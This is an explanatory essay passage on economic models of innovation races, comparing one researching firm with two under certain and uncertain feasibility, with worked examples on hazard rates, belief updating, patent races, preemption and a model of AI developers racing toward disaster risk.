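# Does competition always improve welfare in innovation races? One firm against two when research may fail

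## The comparison and how it is scored

An innovation race is a contest in which two or more firms try to make the same invention and the first to succeed takes most or all of the reward. Patents create such races because the law grants the exclusive right to a single inventor. Governments also create them when they offer a prize or set two contractors to work on the same design. Economists have built mathematical models of these races since the late 1970s. Most early models assume that firms know they can make the invention, so the only open questions are who will succeed first, how soon and at what cost. In many real projects, nobody knows at the start whether the invention can be made, and every firm may give up before anyone succeeds.

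A new fighter jet is one such project. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, describe a manufacturer that must first develop a new supersonic engine. Its engineers don't know in advance whether the engine will ever work, and if years pass without success, they come to suspect that it won't. A defense ministry that wants the jet can assign the engine research to a single firm or let two firms race, each researching the engine separately and paying its own costs.

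Drug development has the same structure. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, give the example of the search for an Alzheimer's drug that acts on the protein plaques in patients' brains. Innovative approaches had failed for years when they wrote, and Pfizer had left Alzheimer's research in January 2018 while its competitors continued.

A firm that does the research alone need not be the only seller afterwards. The ministry could give the engine research to one company and then license three manufacturers to build the result, while two drug companies may race for a patent that leaves the winner alone in the market. *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow* (Baker 2007), an essay on antitrust law, separates competition in research from competition in selling. Baker argues that firms try harder when they race for the same new product. Firms that already compete in selling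 an old product also have a reason to innovate, because a better product lets them escape the competition. But a firm that expects stiff competition after the invention has less reason to start, because it will earn less from it. The old debate between Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow is mostly about the product market. Schumpeter suggested that monopolists may innovate more, and Arrow replied that a monopolist has more to lose because its new product displaces its own old one. To compare one researcher with two, it helps to hold the reward for the invention fixed, so that later prices and profits do not affect the result.

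The firms also need a rule for dividing that reward. Under winner-take-all, the first firm to succeed gets all of it. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) compares this with equal sharing, where every firm that succeeds by a deadline receives the same part of the prize. In Das and Klein, the first firm to succeed keeps a share of the payoff that ranges from one half, when there is no patent protection, to all of it. Real patents often give the winner less than the full payoff, since a loser may be able to invent around the winner's claims.

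### The hazard rate

The standard way to describe uncertain research is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a firm still researching succeeds. If the rate is constant, the average wait is one divided by the rate, so a firm with a rate of 0.5 a year waits two years on average. Its probability of success within one year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent rather than 50 percent, because the rate applies only while the firm has not yet succeeded. Within two years the probability is 63 percent. Half of all such projects finish in under 1.4 years, but a minority take much longer and raise the average to two. If two firms work independently at 0.5 a year each, their rates add up to 1 a year, and the average wait for the first success falls to one year.

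With a constant hazard rate, a firm's chance of success at any moment doesn't depend on its past research. A firm that has worked for three years without success faces the same two-year average wait as a firm that started this morning, just as a coin that has come up tails five times is no more likely to come up heads on the sixth toss. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, counts this as a defect of the usual models, because what a firm has learned so far then has no effect on how it behaves. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, the hazard rate instead depends on the total time a firm has spent on research. Most of the literature still uses the constant rate, largely because it keeps the mathematics simple.

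A constant, known hazard rate above zero is a strong assumption, because it means that a firm that never gives up is certain to succeed eventually. Hussain, in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, credits the economist Jay Choi with noticing that a known hazard rate therefore assumes that the invention is possible, and gives one example where this was widely believed and one where it was in doubt. In the 1970s Eli Lilly organized a race to make synthetic human insulin with recombinant DNA. People in the field thought all four stages of the work were feasible, so only the timing was uncertain. With cold fusion, feasibility itself was uncertain. In 1989 two scientists at the University of Utah, hurrying to beat a rival team in Italy, announced after a single experiment that they had produced fusion energy at room temperature. Many laboratories tried to repeat the result, most of them failed,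 and research tapered off.

### How belief falls

Economists allow for projects like cold fusion by assuming that the hazard rate is positive if the invention is feasible and zero if it is not. The firms do not know whether it is feasible. They start with some probability that it is and revise that probability as time passes without success, using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

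Take 100 engine projects that look alike at the start, of which 80 are feasible. One firm works on each, with a hazard rate of 0.5 a year where success is possible. After two years the firms have solved 63 percent of the feasible projects, and about 29 of the 80 remain unsolved. The 20 impossible projects are unsolved too. A firm that has found nothing after two years is therefore looking at 29 feasible projects out of 49, and its belief in feasibility has dropped from 80 percent to about 60. After four years without success it is down to 35 percent. In general, if the starting belief is p₀, the hazard rate of a feasible project is h, and the firms have put in A years of research in vain, the belief is

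$$p = \frac{p_0\,e^{-hA}}{p_0\,e^{-hA} + 1 - p_0}.$$

The firm estimates its chance of success per year by multiplying this belief by the hazard rate. The estimate falls from 0.40 at the start to 0.30 after two years and 0.18 after four, so the past matters again even though the hazard rate never changes. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, found that firms in this position grow more pessimistic, cut their research spending and may leave the race.

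In a two-firm race each firm can also learn from the other. If both see immediately whether either has succeeded, a year of failure by two firms lowers belief exactly as much as two years of failure by one, so the A in the formula is the two firms' combined research time. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, pointed out that a rival's success at an intermediate stage puts a firm behind, but may also show it that the project is easier than it feared.

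### Three scores

Economists judge arrangements by the preferences of an imagined planner who has all the information and directs all research for society's benefit. Those preferences depend on the planner's goal, and economists commonly use three scores.

Eventual success probability is the chance, seen from the start, that somebody makes the invention before everybody gives up. Halac and colleagues write it as p₀(1 − e^(−hA)), where A is now total research time, the time all firms together would spend before quitting without success. In the engine example, four years of total research time give a probability of 69 percent. More research cannot raise it above 80 percent, because one project in five is impossible.

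This score leaves out both money and delay. Song and Zhao adopt it on the explicit condition that the result is indispensable to society and the cost of the research is trivial by comparison. They find that a single firm sometimes scores higher than two. Their condition suits a ministry that must have the engine. Halac and colleagues justify the score differently, for prize contests that a third party pays for. An organizer who takes the prize money as given can reasonably aim for the highest chance of getting the innovation. Song and Zhao also describe the score as consistent with a wide range of work in economics and law, though how well it fits the legal scholarship is a separate question.

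Outside those conditions the score is misleading, because a planner who cared only about it would never stop funding research. After ten years of failure on the engine, an eleventh year would still raise the probability of success, as seen from the start, by about 0.2 percentage points, so the planner would fund it.

Expected time to success is the average wait until the invention arrives. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a paper on contests between a leader and a follower, considers minimizing this time as one goal a contest designer might have. Success comes at the contestants' combined rate while both stay in, but only at the leader's rate once the follower drops out, so the designer wants to keep the follower going. If there is any chance that success never comes, as when the invention may be impossible, the average wait is infinite. One fix is to average only over the cases that end in success.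 Das and Klein instead let their firms always fall back on an established method with a known hazard rate, so a breakthrough is almost certain to come eventually.

Total surplus is the value of the invention to society minus the cost of all the research, with both discounted so that later gains and costs count for less. *Distributional Competition* (2026) treats a project that never succeeds as one whose breakthrough comes at an infinitely late date, when the prize has a discounted value of zero. Leaving discounting aside, Halac and colleagues show that research is worth its cost as long as the belief in feasibility, times the hazard rate, times the value of the invention is at least the cost per unit of time. If the engine is worth 10 billion dollars and a year of research costs 1 billion, the planner quits when belief falls to 20 percent, after about five and a half years of total research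 time.

The scores can rank the same two arrangements differently. With the same engine numbers, suppose, purely for illustration, that a single firm would give up after four years without success, while two racing firms would each give up after a year and a half.

| | Single firm, up to 4 years | Two-firm race, up to 1.5 years each |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual success probability | 69% | 62% |
| Average time to success, when it comes | 1.4 years | 0.6 years |
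| Chance of success within the first year | 31% | 51% |
| Total surplus, discounting at 5% a year | 4.45 billion | 4.26 billion |
| Total surplus, discounting at 20% a year | 3.74 billion | 3.93 billion |

The single firm is more likely to produce the engine eventually, but the race is faster. The average times make the race look somewhat faster than it is, because firms that quit after eighteen months have no late successes to raise their average. The first-year figures don't have this bias, and they also show the race ahead. The race remains more likely to have succeeded until the end of the third year, when the single firm catches up. Total surplus is higher with the single firm if society discounts at 5 percent a year, and higher with the race if it discounts at 20 percent. At the 5 percent rate, research costs an average of 1.8 billion dollars in the race and 2.0 billion with the single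 firm, because the racing firms give up sooner.

Das and Klein derive a similar split from a full model. Two firms choose between an established method and an innovative one that may be worthless, and one firm is better at using the innovative method. A cartel that maximizes the firms' joint discounted payoff takes the weaker firm off the innovative method early, because each of its failures lowers the shared belief that the method works and leads the stronger firm to abandon it sooner. The breakthrough would come sooner, on average, if the weaker firm kept using the innovative method longer.

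### Two tries, or the same try twice

The common intuition in favor of competition is that two attempts are more likely to produce a success than one. If two firms each have an independent 40 percent chance of success, at least one succeeds 64 percent of the time. Baker also argues that a firm in a tight race works harder than a firm with no rival behind it.

The common worry is duplication, where a second firm may spend as much as the first and add little or nothing to the chance or speed of success. Baker names the wasteful patent race as the leading example of how a society could do too much research, but he considers this a theoretical possibility and thinks it safe to assume that broad pro-innovation policies are beneficial. *Distributional Competition* traces the worry to a gap between private and social gain. A firm values winning the whole prize, while the planner values only how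 much sooner the discovery comes than it would have from a rival. If a firm patents an engine one year before its rival would have, society gains a year's use of the engine and the firm gains the entire patent.

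## When success is certain: speed against cost

Economists first worked out the consequences of that gap in patent-race models published around 1980. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled identical firms that each spend a sum on research and then wait. The more a firm spends, the higher its hazard rate, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply with the same main title, changed only how the firms pay. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published a related model in the same year, and Jennifer Reinganum published versions in 1981 and 1982 in which firms can vary their effort over time.

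In Loury's model and in Lee and Wilde's, each firm's hazard rate is constant and known to be above zero, so no firm ever has a reason to quit. Someone therefore makes the invention eventually, whether one firm is working on it or twenty, and arrangements with different numbers of firms can be compared only on speed and cost. That changes once firms doubt that the invention is possible, but the simpler case shows most clearly how a second firm affects speed and cost.

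### Paying up front and paying along the way

Take a firm with hazard rate h, and let a be the hazard rates of all its rivals added together. The prize is R and the interest rate is r. If the firm pays a lump sum c at the start, as in Loury's model, its expected profit is

$$\frac{hR}{a+h+r}-c.$$

Without r, the fraction would be h/(a + h), the firm's chance of beating its rivals. The r accounts for delay and has the same effect as adding another rival who wins at rate r.

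Castañeda (1993), in *Market Structure and Innovation A Survey of Patent Races*, thinks it excessive to assume that firms commit all their research money at the beginning. Lee and Wilde let the cost run for as long as the race does. If c is now the cost per year, and F is a fixed cost of entering the race, expected profit is

$$\frac{hR-c}{a+h+r}-F.$$

This small change reverses how firms respond to competition. In Loury's model, a firm pays its whole lump sum whether or not it wins. Each new rival lowers the firm's chance of winning but not its cost, so every firm spends less. The invention still arrives earlier, because the extra firms more than make up for the lower spending per firm.

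When research has running costs, every firm spends more as rivals enter. A firm that succeeds today gets the prize but gives up its place in a race it might have won later, so its gain from success is the prize minus the value of staying in the race. Each new rival lowers the value of staying in the race, which raises the gain from succeeding now.

Suppose that a firm must spend four times as much to double its hazard rate, and that spending 1 gives it a rate of 0.5. The prize is 10 and the interest rate is 5 percent.

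| Number of firms | Lump sum: each firm spends | Average wait | Total value | Running cost: each firm spends per year | Average wait | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 2.7 years | 8.26 | 0.38 | 3.3 years | 7.54 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.9 years | 7.08 | 2.88 | 0.6 years | 6.41 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 0.6 years | 6.41 | 4.04 | 0.3 years | 5.88 |

Total value here means the sum of the firms' expected profits, with no entry cost. When the number of firms goes from two to three, spending per firm falls under lump-sum costs, as Loury found, and rises under running costs, as Lee and Wilde found. From one firm to two, it rises in both cases, so Loury's result applies only once there are at least two firms. A firm with no rival that is certain of eventual success gains only some interest on the prize by finishing sooner. A rival adds the risk of losing the prize altogether.

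In this example, the single firm produces more total value than the racing firms but is much slower. Competition pushes the racing firms to a pace at which extra speed is expensive.

### What a second firm adds

The source of the waste is easier to see if firms can't choose their speed. Suppose each firm has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year and a running cost of 1 a year, with the same prize of 10 and interest rate of 5 percent. A single firm expects a profit of (5 − 1)/0.55, or 7.27. In a two-firm race, each firm expects (5 − 1)/1.05, or 3.81, for a total of 7.62.

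The two firms spend 2 a year between them instead of 1, but their race lasts one year on average instead of two. Before discounting, the expected research bill is 2 in both cases, the running cost divided by the hazard rate. A year of research by two firms is as good as two years by one, and it's over sooner. The second firm adds 0.35 to the total, purely because the prize arrives earlier. In general it adds

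$$\frac{r\,(hR-c)}{(h+r)(2h+r)},$$

which is zero if the interest rate is zero. A society that doesn't mind waiting gets nothing from the second firm.

Suppose each firm must pay an entry cost F for a laboratory, equipment and a trained team. The second firm still adds 0.35 through speed, so its entry lowers the total once F exceeds about 0.35. But it enters whenever its own expected profit of 3.81 covers F, so for any F between 0.35 and 3.81 it enters even though the total would be higher without it. If F is 2, the total is 5.27 with one firm and 3.62 with two.

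Entry cuts the first firm's expected profit from 7.27 to 3.81, so 3.46 of the entrant's 3.81 comes from the first firm and only 0.35 is new value. The entrant counts all of it as profit. The duplicated spending is the entry cost, because society pays for two laboratories when one would have been enough to make the invention.

If entry is open to everyone and costs 1, seven firms enter, because a seventh still expects a small profit and an eighth doesn't. The total value of the race falls from 6.27 with one firm to 5.62 with two and 0.89 with seven. With seven firms, the average wait falls to about three and a half months, but together they spend nearly the whole value of the prize.

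The calculations so far assume that the prize equals the invention's full value to society. An invention is often worth much more than its patent, which makes the time saved worth more too. With an entry cost of 1, the second firm is worth having once society values the invention at about 25, or two and a half times the prize. In the earlier table, where firms choose their running cost, the race becomes better than the single firm at a social value of about 20. Gaps of that size are plausible. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, cites case studies of 17 industrial innovations in which Edwin Mansfield and colleagues estimated a median social rate of return of 56 percent, against a private one of 25 percent. Doraszelski also notes that the private return can exceed the social one, because firms surround a core invention with patents that earn them money and block other people's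 improvements.

### Too many firms, working too hard

Loury identified two distortions. For a given number of firms, each one invests more than is best for society because it ignores how its own speed reduces its rivals' chances. Too many firms also enter. If research has increasing returns at low levels of spending, so that a very small laboratory is inefficient, firms keep entering until expected profits reach zero. Lee and Wilde overturned Loury's conclusion that rivals make a firm spend less, but his two conclusions about welfare still held. By the time of Castañeda's survey, the typical finding was too much research by too many firms.

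In 1987, Raaj Sah and Stiglitz challenged the earlier models, which allow each firm only one project. They let firms run as many projects as they like and found that the market then does what a planner would do, as long as the private and social value of an invention are the same. Castañeda attributes this result to the absence of time in their model, which means several projects can succeed together and no one is first. When Castañeda rewrote the model as a race, the market again ran too many projects. However, Sah and Stiglitz's finding that the number of firms does not determine the incentive to innovate still held.

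The comparison between one firm and two depends heavily on whether the single firm can run more than one laboratory. In Doraszelski's example with running costs, two racing firms take three years on average and are worth 0.1282 together. If they cooperated, they would halve their effort, take almost six years and be worth 0.1455. This is the standard finding that racing firms do too much research, but the cooperating firms still have two laboratories. By the same formulas, one firm with one laboratory would take about nine years and be worth only about 0.12, less than the two racing firms together. The race is worth more than the single laboratory here because research is slow and delay loses a lot of value. In the table above, research was fast and the single laboratory was worth more.

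Doraszelski mainly argues that the excess research depends on the winner taking all. If the loser can copy the invention immediately and for free, each firm's research helps its rival, and in the same example each firm does too little.

Reinganum (1982) had already shown, in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, that the effect of rivals on effort depends on imitation. In the model, firms can change the pace at which they accumulate knowledge at any moment, and the hazard rate is proportional to the current pace. With perfect patents, each firm works harder when it has more rivals. When imitators also earn something, every firm works less, and more rivals may reduce effort. Success is not certain, because firms abandon the project at a fixed date. Under perfect patents, extra rivals therefore raise the probability that somebody succeeds before then. But the deadline is exogenous, and firms increase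 their effort as it approaches rather than growing more doubtful. Doraszelski shows that effort becomes constant, as in Lee and Wilde, if one removes the deadline and discounts the prize in the same way as the costs.

All these results depend on a particular formula for how spending turns into speed. *Distributional Competition* drops the formula. Each firm can choose any probability distribution over the date of its breakthrough, including some chance of never having one, and pays more for distributions that make early success more likely. Each firm still values the whole prize, while the planner values only the time saved, so the firms aim for earlier breakthroughs than the planner would choose. The paper proves that, at every date, a firm in the race is at least as likely to have succeeded as it would be under the planner.

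The theorem assumes identical firms whose successes are independent, and a cost that rises ever more steeply as success becomes more likely. Independence rules out the case where all the firms fail together because the invention is impossible. The planner directs as many firms as the market has and gives them all the same research plan. The result shows that rivals hurry too much, but not that one firm would do better than two.

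### Dropping out because one is behind

In the models so far, no firm can have a lead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* analyzes a race in which past research raises a firm's hazard rate, and such a race can become a monopoly almost immediately.

The argument assumes that a single firm would make a profit, that two firms would both lose money if both kept going until the discovery, that one firm starts at least slightly earlier than the other, and that each firm sees what the other is doing and can't come back once it has quit. Early research then loses money from month to month and pays off only through the experience it builds up, so beyond some level of experience a firm will carry on even if its rival never leaves. Both firms work at the same fixed pace, so the leader reaches that level first. It then stays for good, and the follower, which can only lose money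 by staying, has to quit. The follower can foresee this from the beginning, so it quits at once rather than pay for research it would have to abandon.

The follower may have almost the same chance of making the discovery as the leader, since luck still decides who succeeds, but that doesn't help it because it can never become the favorite. Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

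Such a monopoly can be better for society than a race to the end. By the second condition, both firms would lose money in that race, while the single firm makes a profit. If the patent captures the invention's full value, the follower's exit raises total surplus, although the invention arrives later on average. If the invention is worth much more to society than the patent is to its holder, the exit may lower total surplus.

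A ministry or antitrust authority that wants two firms in the race can't ensure this merely by allowing both to enter. Competition survives if the follower has some way to leap ahead, and the same paper describes two. If firms see each other's spending only after a delay, the follower may be able to speed up before the leader notices, though the monopoly returns as the delay shrinks. If research proceeds in stages, a lucky breakthrough in an early stage can put the follower in front.

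The numbers from the worked example can also illustrate a race in stages. Let the race in that example be the final stage, with no entry cost, and add an initial stage that also has a hazard rate of 0.5 but costs 2 a year. When one firm completes the initial stage, its rival could carry on and hope to catch up. Being level in the final stage would be worth 3.81, so at a hazard rate of 0.5 the rival's expected gain from carrying on is 1.90 a year. This is less than the cost of 2 a year, so the rival quits. Both firms are willing to race in the initial stage because the winner will have a monopoly in the final stage, worth 7.27.

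Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, studied a two-stage race in which the firms also choose how much research to do. The leader does more than the follower, so a firm that falls behind tends to fall further behind. If the follower catches up, both firms do more research.

Real laggards often behave differently. In the 2003 paper on knowledge accumulation, Doraszelski cites several empirical studies in which they try to catch up, and gives the race to sequence the human genome as another example. After the company Celera Genomics challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and greatly increased its pace. Celera started as the underdog but, by Doraszelski's account, finished a draft first, in 2000.

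Doraszelski's model can explain such cases, because it lets both past and current research contribute to the hazard rate. A firm with a large stock of knowledge has a good chance of success without much new spending, so it can ease off. The firm with less knowledge eventually works harder, though early in the race it may work less than the leader if knowledge brings increasing returns.

The two predictions call for different policies, and which one applies depends on the technology. Gilbert (2006) writes in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the debate on competition and innovation, that preemption requires a head start that gives a firm a distinct advantage in securing exclusive rights. Without such a head start, several firms can do research at the same time, and each can reasonably expect a return. Gilbert concludes that economists have many clear models of competition and research,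 so the task is to find out which one fits the market in question.

### When going further is dangerous

Society may also have a reason other than money to want slower research. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that wipes out the profits of both. The paper is motivated by the race between AI developers, two of whose chief executives said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if everyone else paused too. In the model, each firm's technology improves steadily until the firm stops for good, and there is no single invention to win. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped.

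If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know they are both rational, the technology always advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it. A monopolist here is a firm whose rival is stuck at the starting point. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain in profit that a firm gets from its own progress, so the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist would.

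There is also an upper limit, the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed that its rival's technology would not improve any further. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too, so neither goes further.

The two limits can be far apart. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms share a market according to their relative technology, and a firm's potential revenue also grows by about 35 percent with each unit of progress. The risk of disaster starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows by about half with each unit of progress. A monopolist stops after 1.9 units, while the upper limit is 3.5. In the computed equilibrium, both firms go to the upper limit, and the probability of a disaster along the way is 78 percent, compared with 44 percent for the monopolist. If the firms split the market equally whatever their technology, the two limits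 coincide and the rivals go no further than a monopolist.

The monopolist's choice need not be the best one for society, because the model counts only the firms' profits. It leaves out the buyers who gain from better technology and any outsiders whom a disaster would harm. If the harm to outsiders is large, even the monopolist goes too far. If buyers gain a lot and a disaster would destroy little apart from the firms' own profits, the monopolist may stop too early.

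The upper limit also depends on how quickly each firm can see that the other has stopped. If there is a delay, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps advancing, and the danger continues, so each firm would like the other to stop first. If the delay is short enough and profits meet a further condition, the firms still stop eventually, and on average they overshoot the upper limit by an amount of the same order as the delay. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The same can happen when each firm has too little confidence that its rival is rational enough to stop.

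## Giving up when nothing is found: the case where one firm and two do equally well

Firms may also leave a race because they come to doubt that anyone can win it. Even without a deadline, a rival or a danger that would stop the research, a firm that keeps finding nothing will eventually give up. The chance that somebody makes the invention then depends on how long the firms persist.

We can reduce the earlier engine project to four quantities: the hazard rate H of a firm working on a feasible engine, the starting probability a that the engine is feasible, the cost c of a year's research, and the prize P for success.

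### When a firm quits

Let p be the firm's current belief that the engine is feasible. Over the next short stretch of time, dt, the firm spends c·dt and succeeds with probability pH·dt. Research pays as long as pHP is at least c, so the firm quits when its belief falls to the exit belief

$$p^*=\frac{c}{HP}.$$

The firm has no reason to carry on at a loss, because further failure can only lower its belief. The interest rate does not appear in the formula, because the firm compares its cost and its chance of winning at the same instant. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, discount all costs and prizes and still find that a firm quits when the prize times the expected hazard rate equals the running cost.

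Putting the exit belief into the formula for falling belief gives the total research time before a firm quits:

$$A^*=\frac{1}{H}\,\ln\frac{a\,(HP-c)}{(1-a)\,c}.$$

The eventual success probability is then

$$a-\frac{(1-a)\,c}{HP-c}.$$

The amount subtracted from a is the chance that the engine is feasible but the firm gives up before finding it.

An example from Song and Zhao uses a = 0.8, H = 1 and P = 1.2, with money in billions of dollars and time in years. If research costs 0.8 a year, the exit belief is 0.8/1.2, or 67 percent. Of 100 such projects, each with one firm, 80 are feasible, and the firms solve 40 of them in 0.693 years. That leaves 40 feasible and 20 impossible projects, so belief has fallen to 67 percent and the firms quit, with an eventual success probability of 40 percent. If research costs only 0.2 a year, the exit belief is 17 percent and a firm persists for 2.996 years.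 By then, firms have solved 76 of the 100 projects, and only four of the remaining 24 are feasible.

Halac and colleagues show that the success probability rises with the starting belief, the prize and the hazard rate, and falls with the cost. The time to quitting can rise or fall with the hazard rate, because a higher rate makes research more worthwhile at any given belief but also makes each month of failure stronger evidence that the project is impossible. With a cost of 0.2 and hazard rates of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, a firm persists for 2.8, 4.2, 3.0 and 1.9 years. The success probability still rises, from 40 percent to 70, 76 and 78 percent, so a firm that gives up sooner may have done so because it tested the idea faster.

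### Two firms, the same exit belief

Suppose a second firm works on the same engine, with the same costs and prospects. Each firm sees at once if the other succeeds, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. In the next instant each firm still spends c·dt and wins P with probability pH·dt, so it quits at the same belief as a single firm would, c/(HP). Each firm also learns from the other's failures, so if neither succeeds, they reach that belief in half the time.

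| | Cost 0.8, single firm | Cost 0.8, two firms | Cost 0.2, single firm | Cost 0.2, two firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit belief | 67% | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Years until research ends without success | 0.693 | 0.347 | 2.996 | 1.498 |
| Total research time | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.996 | 2.996 |
| Eventual success probability | 40% | 40% | 76% | 76% |
| Average years to success, when it comes | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
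| Expected research cost, all firms | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The fear of losing does not make a firm give up sooner, even though a rival lowers the profit it expects from the race as a whole. At a cost of 0.8, a firm on its own expects a profit of 49 million dollars, and each of two racing firms expects half of that. A firm that pays for another week of research is buying only the chance of success in that week. If the rival had already won, the firm would know and would have stopped paying. Both firms could succeed at the same instant, but Halac and colleagues point out that this is too unlikely to matter when time runs continuously.

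In Lee and Wilde's model, rivals make a firm work harder by lowering the value of staying in the race. At the moment a firm quits, that value is zero with or without a rival, so this effect does not change the decision to quit.

Halac and colleagues also prove that no other way of dividing the same prize does better when all successes are public. No firm would work at a belief below c/(HP), because even the whole prize would not justify the effort, and winner-take-all keeps every firm working until that point. Adding more firms changes only the speed of the research.

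As when success is certain, the second firm adds to total surplus only by saving time, so it adds nothing without discounting. Because two firms do everything twice as fast, their combined value at an interest rate r equals that of a single firm at r/2. At a cost of 0.2 and an interest rate of 10 percent, the single firm is worth 597 million dollars and the two competing firms together are worth 618 million. If the second laboratory had an entry cost of more than 21 million dollars, the single firm would be better.

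The size of the prize matters far more than the number of firms. The planner's exit rule uses the invention's value to society instead of the prize P, so the race matches the planner's choice only when the two are equal, as Halac and colleagues find. Suppose the engine is worth 2.4 billion to society and the prize is still 1.2 billion. At a research cost of 0.8, the planner would continue until its belief fell to 33 percent, reaching a success probability of 70 percent. The single firm and the race both reach only 40 percent. Raising the prize to 2.4 billion would close the gap with either one firm or two, but adding a second firm would not.

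Moscarini and Squintani (2007), in *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information*, an earlier version of the same paper, reach the same conclusion about races in which everyone has the same information. The firms quit together, as the planner would have them do. Their 2010 paper gives an example of several teams dropping a line of research at about the same time. In the mid-1980s, Japan's trade ministry, an American consortium, and British and European programs all set out to build "fifth generation" computers, which relied on massive parallel processing. The few machines they produced failed commercially, and by the early 1990s the teams had given up. But because the teams differed in their costs and aims, Moscarini and Squintani think their joint exit may be a sign of private information.

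### What the tie rests on

The tie depends on several assumptions about the firms and the project:

- Each firm sees immediately when the other succeeds. A firm whose rival can withhold a success may be paying to win a race that is already over.
- Each firm knows that the other is still working and has found nothing, so both hold the same belief at every moment.
- Both start with the same information, and neither has a private hunch about the project.
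- The winner takes the whole prize, and the loser gets no benefit from the rival's success. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* shows what can happen otherwise: if the losers gain enough from a breakthrough, firms taper off their effort and stop while the planner would still continue.
- Both firms try the same approach, so it can work for both or for neither.
- The firms are equally good at the research, pay the same costs and value the prize equally.
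- Each firm works at a fixed pace, and a single success completes the invention.

The assumption of immediate news matters even when firms report honestly. Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, divide time into periods and let firms see each other's results only at the end of each one. If a feasible project has a 10 percent chance of success per attempt, two laboratories working for one period have the same 19 percent chance of success as one laboratory working for up to two periods. But the single laboratory skips the second attempt if the first one works, so with no discounting the planner never runs both laboratories at once. The saving from skipped attempts shrinks to zero as the periods get shorter.

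Differences between the firms can break the tie in favor of the race, at least on eventual success. As Moscarini and Squintani (2010) observe, firms with different costs or prizes quit at different times when all information is public. In the engine example, suppose one firm has a cost of 0.8 and the other 0.2. The expensive firm quits when belief falls to 67 percent, and the cheap one continues alone until belief reaches 17 percent. The probability of success is 76 percent, the same as for the cheap firm alone. Adding the expensive firm only speeds up the research, and it raises the expected research cost from 0.27 to 0.43 billion. A ministry that knew which firm was cheap might prefer to hire only that one. If it didn't know and picked the expensive firm, the probability of getting the engine would drop to 40 percent, a risk it avoids by running the race.

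### When firms choose how hard to work

Malueg and Tsutsui let firms choose how much to spend at every moment instead of working at a fixed pace. For a given belief that the project can succeed, a firm tends to work harder when it has more rivals, as in Lee and Wilde. But with more firms, failures also accumulate faster, so firms become pessimistic sooner and reduce their effort. Adding firms can therefore raise or lower effort over time.

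Malueg and Tsutsui relied largely on numerical simulation. Hussain later found a formula for a closely related model, in which each firm's effort equals the probability it assigns to the project being feasible times the effort it would choose if it were certain of that. Effort is the hazard rate a firm would have if the project were feasible, and its cost per year rises with the square of the effort. The table applies the formula to a project with an 80 percent chance of being feasible, a prize of 1 and no discounting.

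| Time without success | Belief, two firms | Belief, three firms | Effort per firm, two firms | Effort per firm, three firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 6 months | 71% | 63% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1 year | 61% | 47% | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 2 years | 44% | 27% | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Each of three competing firms at first works harder than each of two would, but within a year it works less. Hussain therefore warns statisticians that a study of young research fields may find that firms with more competitors do more research, while a study of old, disappointing fields may find the reverse, even if the same model describes both.

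No firm ever quits in Hussain's model, because a firm can cut its spending to almost nothing and still have a small chance of success. Malueg and Tsutsui also charge each firm a fixed amount per year for staying in the race, so firms quit at a definite date.

Letting firms adjust their effort changes the cost of the race, but it need not change the eventual probability of success. Suppose a firm working at pace x has a hazard rate of x on a feasible project and pays 0.02 + x²/2 a year. Research is cheapest at a pace of 0.2, where each unit costs 0.2, and a patient single firm would choose that pace. With a prize of 1.2, it quits when its belief that the project is feasible falls to 17 percent. A racing firm quits at the same belief, because its best possible gain from one more instant of research also reaches zero there. The success probability is therefore 76 percent with one firm or two.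 Before quitting, though, a firm working at any other pace pays more for each unit of research, such as 0.25 at a pace of 0.4.

This may explain why Moscarini and Squintani (2007) seem to reach two conclusions about races with shared information. They write that the firms quit together and achieve the best outcome, but elsewhere that firms in such models do too much research because they duplicate each other's work. The first conclusion holds when the pace of research is fixed, because a year of research by either firm is then equally useful and equally expensive. When firms can speed up at an increasing cost, they can stop at the right point but spend too much getting there.

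### Falling behind and learning from the leader

If the invention takes more than one step, one firm can get ahead, and its rival then has to decide whether to continue. Lippman and McCardle (1987), in *Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning*, analyze this decision for two firms that gain experience as they spend, which raises their chance of making the discovery. "Learning" here means getting better at the research, not finding out whether the invention is possible. How fast a firm learns depends partly on luck, so either firm may pull ahead.

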